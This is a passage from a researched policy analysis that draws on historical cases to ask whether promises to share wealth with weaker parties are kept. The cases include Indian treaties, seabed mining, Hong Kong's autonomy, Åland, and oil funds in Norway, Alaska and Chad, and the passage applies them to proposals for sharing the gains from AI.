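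Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If signing has consequences, it will deter governments that don't expect to comply, and those that do sign then have a reputation to lose. A government that removes restrictions because it plans to sign is also responding to the treaty. They paired signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and were similar on other measures, and again found that signing had a large effect. Their method can't account for unmeasured differences, such as a government's private determination to open its economy.

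*Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) used a model that allows for such hidden differences with fewer rigid assumptions than von Stein's. It found both screening and a smaller but longer-lasting constraint.

| Study | Fall in the chance of restrictions due to signing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons (2000) | Up to 27 percentage points | Fades over about five years |
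| von Stein | 13 points | Almost gone by the second year without restrictions |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points (plausible range 4 to 43) | Measured only to the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points on average | At least ten years |

Treaties therefore probably have some force of their own, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a shift from a right-wing to a left-wing government weakened Article VIII's effect but did not end it, which is mildly encouraging about the type shift problem.

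The Article VIII evidence is much less informative about the power shift problem. Countries signed Article VIII largely to reassure investors and trading partners whose money they wanted, so the treaty worked on governments that still needed the good opinion of others. A promise to share wealth with poorer countries may also be harder to keep because it falls outside trade and finance. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside those two areas have often failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the main feature negotiators could add to improve them.

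### Treaties with American Indian nations

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Indian peoples. Before 1812, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the colonising powers lacked the military strength to defeat the Indians, and treaties were a practical alternative to war. The settlers' share of the population then grew, and they used treaties to acquire land from peoples who had little choice but to sell.

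*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) summarises a study of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. Spirling used software to compare their wording and placed each on a scale from less to more harsh towards the tribe. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Indian nations and gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements, but Spirling found little sign that this changed the terms. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, its particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party.

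The timing fits that conclusion but can't prove it, since American politics and the demand for land also changed in the 1820s. The scale also measures the terms the tribes had to accept, not whether the United States kept its side of the treaties.

The stronger side often broke its promises, and sometimes its own citizens broke them first. In 1786 Kentucky militiamen attacked the Shawnee, who had recently signed a treaty with the United States. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how they murdered a chief who was carrying only a copy of the treaty and an American flag. A few treaties let the stronger side change the terms. An 1861 treaty with the Arapaho and Cheyenne let the president modify the provisions of earlier treaties with Congress's assent.

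Other treaties seemed to offer strong protection. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that when Congress ended treaty-making that year, it agreed to honour about 368 ratified treaties. One of them, signed with the Kiowa and Comanche at Medicine Lodge in 1867, made any sale of their shared reservation invalid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. The tribes objected that there were too few signatures and that the commissioners had obtained some by fraud, but Congress approved an altered version of the sale in 1900.

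Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress had full authority over tribal property and could override a ratified treaty, even one that gave the tribes a veto. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the signatures were valid. It also held that judges had to presume Congress acted in good faith. By then the government had already opened more than two million acres of Kiowa and Comanche land to settlers.

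### When courts enforced the old treaties

The Lakota and other Sioux had a similar three-quarters clause in the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), which reserved the Black Hills for them. After prospectors found gold there, Congress cut off food rations until the Sioux gave up the land. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement to give it up, but Congress took the Black Hills anyway in 1877.

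In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court declined to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, as it had presumed in *Lone Wolf*. It held that the government had taken the land without fair payment and owed $17.1 million plus 5 per cent simple interest for 103 years, a total of about $105 million. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. They could win only because Congress had passed a law in 1978 letting the courts rehear a claim the Sioux had lost in 1942.

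Other rulings have given tribes more than money. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld the right of tribes in Washington State to up to half of the salmon harvest in their traditional waters, under treaties from the 1850s. In 1999 it upheld hunting and fishing rights that the Mille Lacs Ojibwe had kept under an 1837 treaty. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) it ruled, by five votes to four, that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for criminal law purposes, because Congress had never clearly abolished the reservation.

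These decisions are evidence against the view that a promise to a powerless party is worthless. The treaty texts outlasted the tribes' military strength by more than a century and could still be used once judges and politicians became more willing to enforce them. A change in officials' willingness to keep a promise can therefore also help the weaker party. In the Washington case, the federal government had sued the state on the tribes' behalf.

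But by then the tribes had gained political and legal power, because their members were American citizens who could vote, hire lawyers and sue in American courts. Foreign recipients of an AI share would have none of these advantages. The rulings also did not overturn *Lone Wolf*'s main point. Even in *McGirt*, the Court accepted that Congress could break its promise to the Creek Nation if it said so clearly. The treaties have protected tribes much better against state governments and vague laws than against a Congress determined to take something valuable.

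### Sharing the wealth of the seabed

Treaties with Indian nations mostly dealt with land that people were already using. The law of the seabed is a closer parallel to AI, because states agreed to share gains that nobody had yet made. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and other metals. In the 1970s governments expected mining to begin fairly soon, and only a few rich countries had the technology for it.

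The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds, with particular regard for poorer countries. Sharing went well beyond cash:

- A company applying for a licence had to identify enough seabed for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
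- Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy it elsewhere.
- Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

The United States voted against the Convention, and Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries that lacked the money and technology to make the system work.

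In 1994 the weaker parties accepted a revision that gave up much of their promised share in order to bring in the United States. It removed the limits on production and the duties to transfer technology and to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin with joint ventures. It also let groups of major states block decisions in the Authority's council and guaranteed a seat there for the world's largest economy. The reserved sites and the general principle of sharing survived. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate has never voted on the Convention, and the United States remains outside it.

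Those concessions were easier to make because metal prices had fallen and mining seemed far off. The rich states could refuse to ratify the treaty until the others changed the terms, so they did not have to break a promise after growing stronger. A leading state in AI could do the same with any treaty that needed its participation.

In 1980 the United States passed its own law taxing any seabed mining by American companies and setting the revenue aside to be shared under a future international treaty. The tax expired in 1990, and by then no one had mined commercially.

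In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters without the Authority's approval, and to report on whether a benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US regulator let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single process, and The Metals Company filed a new application covering a larger area. At the start of 2026 the Authority had no agreed rules for commercial mining and no final formula for dividing the proceeds.

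The countries that were promised a share still have some external leverage. The Metals Company relies on a Swiss-based contractor for its mining ship and has planned to process the metal in Japan. Switzerland and Japan belong to the Convention, so their governments could make it harder for those partners to take part. That leverage would shrink if the United States built its own ships and refineries.

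## Hong Kong's promised fifty years of autonomy

In 1984 China promised to let Hong Kong largely govern itself until 2047. Few promises to a weaker party have had so many safeguards. China made the promise in a treaty with Britain, repeated it in a constitutional law and let the city keep its own courts, while foreign governments and investors watched. The balance of power then changed. Britain's economy was bigger than China's in 1984, but by 2025 it was about a fifth the size.

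### What China promised

Britain held most of Hong Kong on a lease that ended in 1997, and it could not have defended the rest against China. But Britain could offer an orderly handover of a rich city whose investors might otherwise have fled. The two governments signed the Sino-British Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984, ratified it in May 1985 and registered it with the United Nations that June, according to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *The Joint Declaration and Its Implementation*.

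The treaty text, available in "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Declaration of the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1984), commits China to leave several things unchanged for fifty years after the handover:

- Hong Kong would have its own government, legislature and independent courts, including a final court of appeal.
- Residents would keep freedoms such as speech, the press, assembly and the right to strike.
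- The city would keep its own currency, free movement of capital and separate customs territory.
- Beijing would levy no taxes there, and Hong Kong would spend all its revenue on itself.

The treaty created no tribunal to hear complaints of a breach. A liaison group of British and Chinese officials met until 2000, but it could only consult. The Hong Kong Yearbook's *The Sino-British Joint Declaration on the Future of Hong Kong* (1984) records that even disagreements in the commission on land leases went back to the two governments. China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Britain could not sue there without China's consent. The UK Government's *Introduction to the Agreement*, a draft of its 1984 White Paper, fairly described the legal status of such a treaty as the "highest possible form of bilateral commitment between sovereign states", but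 that status gave Britain no means of enforcing the treaty.

### Where Beijing kept control

In 1990, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, turned the promise into a domestic law that serves as Hong Kong's constitution. CECC's copy of the law, *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990), repeats the fifty-year guarantee but leaves important powers with the Congress's standing committee, a smaller body that acts between the yearly sessions.

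| Subject | What Hong Kong received | What Beijing kept |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Its own legislature (Article 17) | The standing committee can strike down local laws on central matters (17) and apply national laws on matters outside the city's autonomy (18) |
| Chief executive | Selection within Hong Kong, with universal suffrage as the "ultimate aim" (45) | The final appointment, and no deadline for reaching the aim |
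| Security | A duty to pass its own laws against treason and subversion (23) | Emergency powers (18) |
| Courts | The last word in individual cases (19) | The last word on what the Basic Law means (158) |

The provision that mattered most was Article 158, which, as quoted in *Textual History*, gives the standing committee the power to interpret the Basic Law and has it authorise Hong Kong's courts to interpret the law when they decide cases. Tam Yiu-chung, a pro-Beijing politician who helped draft the Basic Law, knew in the 1980s that this might clash with the courts' power of final judgment, according to the South China Morning Post's *Unpacking Hong Kong's laws 25 years after handover*. Like Hobbes's sovereign, the Communist Party made the promise and also controlled the body that interpreted it.

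### The first interpretations

Hong Kong's own government requested the first interpretation. In January 1999 the Court of Final Appeal ruled that children born on the mainland had the right to live in Hong Kong if a parent was a permanent resident, even if the parent had gained that status after the birth. Quartz's *A brief history of Beijing's interpretations of Hong Kong's Basic Law* recounts that the government estimated 1.6 million people would come within ten years. The chief executive asked the standing committee to step in, and it rejected the court's reading that June. The Peking University legal scholar Jiang Shigong describes the dispute as a disagreement over how to determine the drafters' original intention. Even on that view, Beijing had shown that it could overrule the city's highest court.

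The second interpretation, in April 2004, went further by requiring Beijing's agreement before Hong Kong could begin to change how it chose its chief executive or legislature. The third, in 2005, settled how long a replacement chief executive would serve. In 2011 the Court of Final Appeal itself asked for the fourth, on whether foreign states could be sued in Hong Kong.

Residents could still stop their government in this period. In 2003 it proposed the security law that Article 23 called for, and about half a million people marched against it on 1 July. A pro-business party then withdrew its support, the government dropped the bill, and Beijing accepted the defeat.

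### From the White Paper to the security law

In June 2014 China's government published a White Paper claiming "comprehensive jurisdiction" over Hong Kong. The paper described the city's autonomy as a power that the central government had delegated, and listed judges among the administrators who had to be patriotic.

That August the standing committee set the terms for electing the chief executive by universal suffrage. Voters would choose between two or three candidates, but each candidate would need the support of more than half of a nominating committee that Beijing's allies would dominate. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, and opposition legislators voted the plan down in 2015. Hong Kong therefore kept its old system, in which a small committee chose the chief executive.

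In November 2016, after two newly elected legislators used their oath-taking to protest against China, the standing committee issued a fifth interpretation of the Basic Law, requiring oaths to be sincere and solemn. It did so while a local court was still considering the case. Six legislators eventually lost their seats. The Court of Appeal held that Hong Kong's judges had no power to decide whether an official interpretation was valid, according to I-CONnect's *Two Kinds of Unconstitutional Constitutional Interpretations*. A government that decides what the law means can thus respect judges' independence and still escape their rulings. *The Rise, Retreat and Resurgence of Judicial Power in Hong Kong* finds that the courts always deferred when a case involved the validity of Beijing's decisions, but otherwise guarded their role as the Basic Law's main interpreters.

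On 30 June 2017, the day before the handover's twentieth anniversary, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a "historical document" with no remaining practical significance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text, in which both governments agree to implement policies that run until 2047.

The largest changes followed the protests of 2019, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. The government withdrew the bill, but the protests grew into a wider revolt with serious violence, and police arrested more than 10,000 people. On 30 June 2020 the standing committee imposed a National Security Law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law created broadly defined crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life. It also let the chief executive choose which judges could hear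 these cases and set up a mainland security office that local police and courts could not supervise.

In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules. Voters had directly elected 35 of the legislature's 70 seats, but they now elect 20 of 90. A committee vets every candidate, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. In 2022 John Lee became chief executive as the only candidate. The new legislature, which had no opposition members, unanimously passed the local security law in March 2024, 21 years after the march that stopped the first attempt.

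### Prosecutions and party closures

By June 2025 police had arrested 332 people for national security offences, and courts had convicted at least 165, according to the UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026). In the largest case, 45 politicians and activists received sentences of four to ten years over an unofficial primary they had organised in 2020 in the hope of winning a majority in the legislature. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed eleven of them to take their case to the top court. Beijing could override the result by interpreting the security law, as the blogger biglychee pointed out (*In the courts*, 2026).

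The newspaper owner Jimmy Lai received 20 years in prison in February 2026, the longest sentence so far under that law (ABC News' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026)). In September, three organisers of the city's annual vigil for the Tiananmen Square dead received between five and just over seven years, China's state-run Global Times reported (Chen's *‘Hong Kong Alliance’ fined HK$1.5m, three former leaders jailed* (2026)). Joshua Wong, a leader of the 2014 protests, was due for release in January 2027, but in November he received another ten years, which he has appealed (ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong* (2026)).

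The Civic Party closed in 2023 and the League of Social Democrats in June 2025. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted to disband that December. Chilton and Versteeg found that rights hold up better when organisations can defend them, but in Hong Kong the government removed those organisations first.

The collusion cases also weakened the link between residents and their foreign supporters. The court that convicted Lai held that asking for foreign sanctions was a crime even if no country imposed any, and that an indirect or implied request could be enough. A weaker party that relies on outside pressure usually has to tell outsiders about a breach and ask them to act, but people in Hong Kong can now go to prison for asking.

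### Two readings of the same promise

China and Hong Kong's government say the promise is being kept. In October 2026, a Hong Kong government spokesman said that the city still has a high degree of autonomy and that every state may pass security laws, as Britain has (*HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report*, 2026). He said residents' freedoms remain protected but, as everywhere, are not absolute. He also denied that the Joint Declaration gives Britain any right to supervise Hong Kong.

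Britain has said since Hong Kong's electoral overhaul in 2021 that China is in breach of the Joint Declaration. A minister told Parliament on 6 November 2026 that China "remains in an ongoing state of non-compliance" (UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026)).

Beijing's legal case on elections is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The treaty requires a legislature "constituted by elections" and a chief executive chosen by election or consultation, but it doesn't mention universal suffrage, which appears only in the Basic Law, as an aim with no date. Britain's case is much stronger on freedom of speech, the press and association, which the treaty names, and on public order, which the treaty makes the responsibility of Hong Kong's government. The security law gave part of that responsibility to a mainland office. Much of the remaining dispute is about the meaning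 of "high degree of autonomy", a phrase as vague as "a fair share".

China has faced few consequences for being found in breach. Britain suspended its extradition treaty, summoned the Chinese ambassador and raised Lai's case with President Xi Jinping, but its trade with Hong Kong still grew by 13.8 per cent, to £28.3 billion, in the year to September 2025. The United States went further in 2020, ending Hong Kong's special trade treatment and imposing sanctions on senior officials, but Beijing kept the law in force.

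Britain did more for the residents by helping them leave. From January 2021 to September 2025, it granted over 230,000 visas to Hong Kong people who held a form of British nationality, and to their families. A state that can't enforce a promise may still be able to compensate some of the people who relied on it.

### Did Beijing need the city less?

A common explanation is that China kept its word only while it depended on Hong Kong's economy. World Bank figures in current dollars allow a rough test.

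| Year | Hong Kong's GDP as a percentage of mainland China's | What happened to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 18 | China took over and left most institutions alone |
| 2003 | 10 | Beijing accepted the withdrawal of the security bill |
| 2014 | 3 | White Paper and restrictive election decision |
| 2020 | 2 | National Security Law |
| 2025 | 2 | Last large opposition parties closed |

The long-run trend fits this explanation better than the timing does. Most of the economic decline came before 2014, while most of the loss of autonomy came after 2019, when the percentage was hardly changing. The decline may have made a crackdown less risky economically without causing it.

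GDP is also a poor measure of how much Beijing needed Hong Kong. Mainland China restricts the movement of capital, so its companies use Hong Kong to raise money from foreigners. In 2025 companies raised more in new share listings there than in any other financial centre, so Beijing evidently still valued the city's markets. It seems to have needed investors more than it needed contented residents, and most investors stayed as long as their money and contracts were safe.

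The 2019 protests best explain the timing of the security law, which came within about a year of their start. In the local elections of November 2019, the opposition won control of 17 of the 18 district councils, which gave Beijing reason to fear that it would lose the legislature next. But the protests can't explain the White Paper, the 2016 interpretation or the 2017 statement, which came earlier and probably helped to cause the protests.

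A change of leadership is another possible explanation. Zhao Ziyang, the premier who signed the Joint Declaration for China, lost power in 1989 after opposing the use of force against the Tiananmen protesters, and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Xi, who became party leader in 2012, has tightened political control across China. This looks like the type shift problem, although Beijing had already claimed a veto over electoral reform in 2004.

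Chinese leaders had also long feared that Hong Kong could become a base for opposition to the party. After many residents supported the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, the drafters of the Basic Law added subversion and foreign political ties to Article 23. Worsening relations with the United States probably strengthened this fear. Macau, a former Portuguese territory with a similar guarantee, had no comparable protests, yet its authorities barred 21 candidates, most of them pro-democracy, from its 2021 legislative election. This suggests that Beijing was not reacting only to the protests in Hong Kong.

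These explanations are compatible, and a single case can't establish how much each contributed. The most plausible account is that China's growth made a breach less damaging to China, a more controlling leadership was readier to accept the damage, and the protests convinced that leadership that waiting was dangerous. China judged the penalties bearable even though it lacked overwhelming power and faced a hostile and richer United States.

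### What has survived

Hong Kong has kept much of what the treaty promised. It still sets its own budget and issues its own currency, which it keeps within a narrow band against the US dollar, and it has no capital controls. It remains a separate customs territory and a member of the World Trade Organization in its own right. The British government finds no evidence of political interference in civil and commercial cases. The treaty's economic promises have held much better than those about political rights.

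Most of this is useful to Beijing. A convertible currency and common-law courts attract foreign capital that the mainland's system would deter. The protection also has limits for owners who clash with the state. Hong Kong's government has asked a court to confiscate more than HK$120 million ($15 million) of Lai's assets. In 2025, a Hong Kong company's sale of its overseas ports stalled while it waited for approval from mainland regulators.

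Usefulness to Beijing doesn't explain everything that survived. In 2025 a jury cleared seven defendants of a bomb conspiracy, and judges ruled against the government over the rights of transgender people and same-sex parents. Beijing gained nothing obvious from these decisions but had little reason to prevent them. Even in such cases, the authorities did not fully obey the courts. The top court had given the government until October 2025 to create a legal framework for same-sex couples, but the legislature rejected the government's bill by 71 votes to 14.

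A leading state could treat a promise to share the gains from AI in the same way. It might keep paying citizens or a region because the payments helped maintain stability, while removing their means of objecting to a future cut. The recipients could look well protected for years, even though their only protection was the government's continuing interest in paying them.

### Åland, where a guarantee lasted

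Finland has kept a similar promise for more than a century. The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, have about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. After Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to join Sweden. In 1921 the Council of the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, which agreed to protect the islanders' language, control of land and self-government. A separate treaty among ten states barred military bases there.

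The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but Finland later widened Åland's powers. The islands also receive a fixed share of the Finnish state's revenue, a little under half of one per cent, so they are a working example of a promised share as well as promised autonomy.

A crucial difference between Åland's written guarantees and Hong Kong's is that Åland must consent to changes. Finland can change the law on Åland's autonomy only if the islands' parliament agrees and the Finnish parliament passes the change by the procedure for constitutional amendments. Beijing could reinterpret the Basic Law and rewrite Hong Kong's election rules without the city's consent.

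A veto on paper didn't save the Kiowa reservation, so the text of Åland's guarantee can't fully explain why it lasted. Finland is far stronger than Åland, but breaking the promise would have angered Sweden, a close partner, and Finland's own Swedish-speaking minority, whose party has often sat in governing coalitions. Keeping the promise required little of Finland, and the islanders never threatened the government's hold on power. Finland also remained a democracy in which courts and voters could object. Åland shows that a guarantee can last after the international body that supervised it has gone, but Finland has never been strong enough to disregard both its neighbours and its own voters.

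## Resource funds and revenue-sharing rules

Åland receives a fixed share of Finnish revenue under a *revenue-sharing rule*, which settles in advance how a government must divide an income. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a pool of investments that a state owns. Oil states often build one so that their income will outlast the oil. Several plans for sharing the gains from AI with citizens combine the two by having the state put taxes on AI or shares in AI companies into a fund and pay out part of the fund's value every year.

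The rules of a revenue-sharing fund can protect its capital, limit annual government withdrawals, or guarantee a payment to each recipient. A government can follow one of these rules while breaking another.

### Cutting the payout or spending the capital

In this invented example, a fund holds 1,000, earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and pays citizens 5 per cent of its value, or 50, each year. A legislature that wants the money for something else could halve the payout and spend the other 25. It could instead take 500 of the capital at once, or 100 a year for five years.

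| What the legislature does | Payout in year 1 | Payout in year 6 | What a later legislature needs to restore 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 50 | 50 | – |
| Halves the payout | 25 | 25 | A vote |
| Takes 500 of capital at once | 25 | 25 | A vote and 500 |
| Takes 100 of capital a year for five years | 50 | 25 | A vote and 500 |

Suppose a fund of 1,000 earns 5 per cent interest and pays out 50 a year. If the legislature permanently halves the payout, recipients lose as much as if it had spent half the capital, because 25 a year for ever is worth 500 today. But if a new legislature restores the payout after four years, recipients lose only 100 in total, whereas spent capital is much harder to get back.

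The gradual raid is also the easiest to miss, because the first cheque doesn't change and recipients lose 50 over the first five years, compared with 125 if the legislature halves the payout. Recipients will notice a cut to the payout at once, so there is a good case for giving the capital the strongest legal protection and leaving them to defend the payout, assuming they are still able to.

### Norway's spending guideline

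Norway's oil fund, created in 1990, now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026). By law, the state's oil income goes into the fund, and money leaves only when parliament votes to transfer it to the budget.

The limit on those transfers has less legal force than its reputation suggests, because it comes from a policy paper that parliament endorsed. A majority could drop it in any budget, and nobody could sue. Since 2001 governments have followed the paper's guideline that spending from the fund should, over time, match its expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017.

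Governments have generally followed the guideline anyway. They exceeded it in 2009 and 2020, during the financial crisis and the pandemic, as it allows in bad years, and then reduced their withdrawals. The 2026 budget planned to use about 2.8 per cent of the fund. Most parties support the guideline, and it has the qualities Weingast wanted in a written rule, because journalists can compare each budget with a single number.

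Parliament can act quickly, though. In November 2025 it suspended the fund's ethical rules on selling shares after the government warned that they might force the fund to sell its stakes in large American technology companies.

Norway's oil fund does not send cheques to citizens. Its money covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, so they benefit through schools, hospitals and pensions. Norway has protected the fund's capital and spending limit well, but it never guaranteed citizens a payment, so its record offers no evidence of how such a guarantee would hold up.

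### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund and to limit the fund's capital to income-producing investments. In 1982 the state began paying every resident an equal yearly dividend, under a formula set by ordinary law.

For over thirty years Alaska paid the dividend its formula required. People who received the dividend came to defend it, as Levinson's account of political feedback would predict. In 1999 officials asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and about 83 per cent said no.

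Oil prices collapsed in 2014. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so its budget was soon deep in deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which the legislature must appropriate each year like any other spending and the governor can veto.

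In 2018 the legislature passed a law allowing the state to draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, for services and dividends together. The old formula is still on the books, but legislators no longer follow it. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill that Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026, list what Alaskans have received since:

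| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The 2022 figure included a one-off payment for energy costs. The dividend, the unprotected part of the promise, was the same dollar amount in 2025 as when it was first paid in 1982, although American prices have more than tripled since then. Meanwhile the fund, the protected part, has grown to over $89 billion, according to a summary of the Sanders bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

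Alaskans had many ways to object to the dividend cut, including voting. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature wouldn't agree to pay it because that would have required deep cuts to services or new taxes. Reducing the dividend was arguably a fair democratic choice and not a betrayal, since the same residents use the schools and would pay the taxes.

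Alaska's experience gives reason to doubt that a large group of recipients will always protect a dividend. Recipients' votes have kept the dividend in place, but legislators reset the amount every year. A government rich from AI would find it harder to claim that it couldn't afford a dividend, though it would always have other uses for the money.

### Chad's bargain with the World Bank

Chad made its promise to an outsider, the World Bank. In the late 1990s, oil companies led by Exxon wanted to build a pipeline from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon. They wanted the Bank involved, partly because both governments would be reluctant to offend it. The Bank insisted that Chad first pass a law on how it would spend the oil revenue.

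The 1999 law reserved a tenth of the state's royalties and dividends for future generations. It required 80 per cent of the rest to go to priorities such as health, education and roads, and 5 per cent to the region that produced the oil. The oil companies paid into an account in London, and a committee that included members from outside government had to approve the spending. The arrangement was nearly complete on paper, but the law did not cover income taxes on the companies or oil from later fields.

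Oil began to flow in Chad in 2003. In December 2005, when President Idriss Déby was fighting rebels and wanted weapons, parliament abolished the reserve for future generations, added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share the government could spend freely.

The World Bank stopped its lending and froze the London account. Déby threatened to halt oil production. In 2006 the Bank accepted most of the changes in return for a new pledge from Chad to spend 70 per cent of the budget on priority programmes. By 2008 oil was bringing in over a billion dollars a year. That September Chad paid off the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, which was less than a month's oil income, and the Bank withdrew.

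This is an unusually clear case of the power shift problem. The Bank had great influence before the pipeline existed, because without the Bank Chad might have had no oil revenue. Once the pipeline was running, the Bank could only threaten to withhold loans that Chad, with its oil revenue, no longer needed. Citizens might have enforced the rules instead, but Déby stayed in power until his death in 2021. His son Mahamat succeeded him, parliament removed the limit on presidential terms in October 2025, and the 1999 safeguards have never been restored.

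### Kurdistan's share of Iraq's budget

Iraq's 2005 constitution entitles its regions to a fair share of national revenue but gives no figure. Yearly budgets allocated the Kurdistan Region, which has its own government and armed forces, 17 per cent of what remained after national expenses such as defence.

In early 2014 Baghdad stopped paying the Kurdistan region its share of revenue. The region had begun exporting oil through its own pipeline link to Turkey, which Baghdad said broke the bargain. The Kurds replied that the constitution allowed those exports. When a share depends on the recipient's conduct, the payer has a reason to stop paying whenever the two sides disagree about that conduct. A leading state could likewise withhold AI gains it had promised in return for, say, compliance with safety rules.

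The Kurds had leverage through their oil, soldiers and votes in the national parliament. It worked best when Baghdad was in trouble. In December 2014, six months after the Islamic State group captured Mosul, Baghdad agreed to resume paying the region's 17 per cent share in return for 550,000 barrels of oil a day. That deal collapsed in 2015. By late 2017 Islamic State had lost most of its territory, and when the Kurds held a referendum on independence, Baghdad sent troops to retake the oilfields around Kirkuk. The 2018 budget cut the region's share to 12.67 per cent. Baghdad said this matched the region's share of Iraq's population, which a 2024 census put at about 14 per cent.

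International arbitration helped Baghdad, the stronger side, against the Kurdish region. In 2023 a tribunal in Paris found that Turkey had breached a pipeline treaty with Iraq by carrying Kurdish oil without Baghdad's consent, and the pipeline closed for two and a half years. The region had no treaty under which it could take Baghdad to arbitration. In 2024 Iraq's top court ordered Baghdad to pay the region's public employees directly, but in May 2025 the finance ministry again stopped paying them, arguing that the region had used up its share.

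Exports restarted in September 2025 under a temporary agreement, but Iraq still had no national law on dividing oil revenue at the start of 2026. Baghdad can set a new percentage in any budget without the kind of consent Finland needs from Åland.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known early plan for sharing the gains from AI was for companies, not states, to bind themselves. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits that were extraordinarily large compared with the world's output. A company would pay nothing unless its profits reached that level, so signing early would cost it little.

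Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets. A company would pay 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $3 trillion in profits would pay $9 billion at the 1 per cent rate and $400 billion at the 20 per cent rate, or about 14 per cent of its profits.

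The clause's main attraction is that companies might agree to it early, because the windfall seems remote. But Chad also agreed while its oil was still in the ground, and the clause's main weakness is that someone would need to enforce the contract after the company had become richer than most countries. The state where the company is based could also override the contract by taxing the windfall first or forbidding payments abroad.

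In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and assigned everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises enough. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won some conditions because they had the power to go to court. The nonprofit received a very valuable stake in return for what it gave up, but humanity at large, which the original promise was meant to benefit, had no vote on the exchange.

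### What the AI companies propose

The companies' more recent ideas leave the sharing to governments. In a 2026 plan, OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The summary of the Sanders bill quotes an Anthropic proposal for national wealth funds "with stakes in AI". In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, and mentioned investment accounts for everyone as another possibility.

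These sketches leave open the points that decided the older cases. A fund could pay for public services, as Norway's does, or send people cheques, as Alaska's does. In either case, a legislature would control the payout unless the drafters prevented it.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders's bill is much more specific. It would impose a one-time tax on every company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related revenue. Each company would pay in newly issued shares, giving the public half ownership. Larger firms would have to split off their AI businesses first. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5 per cent distribution could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

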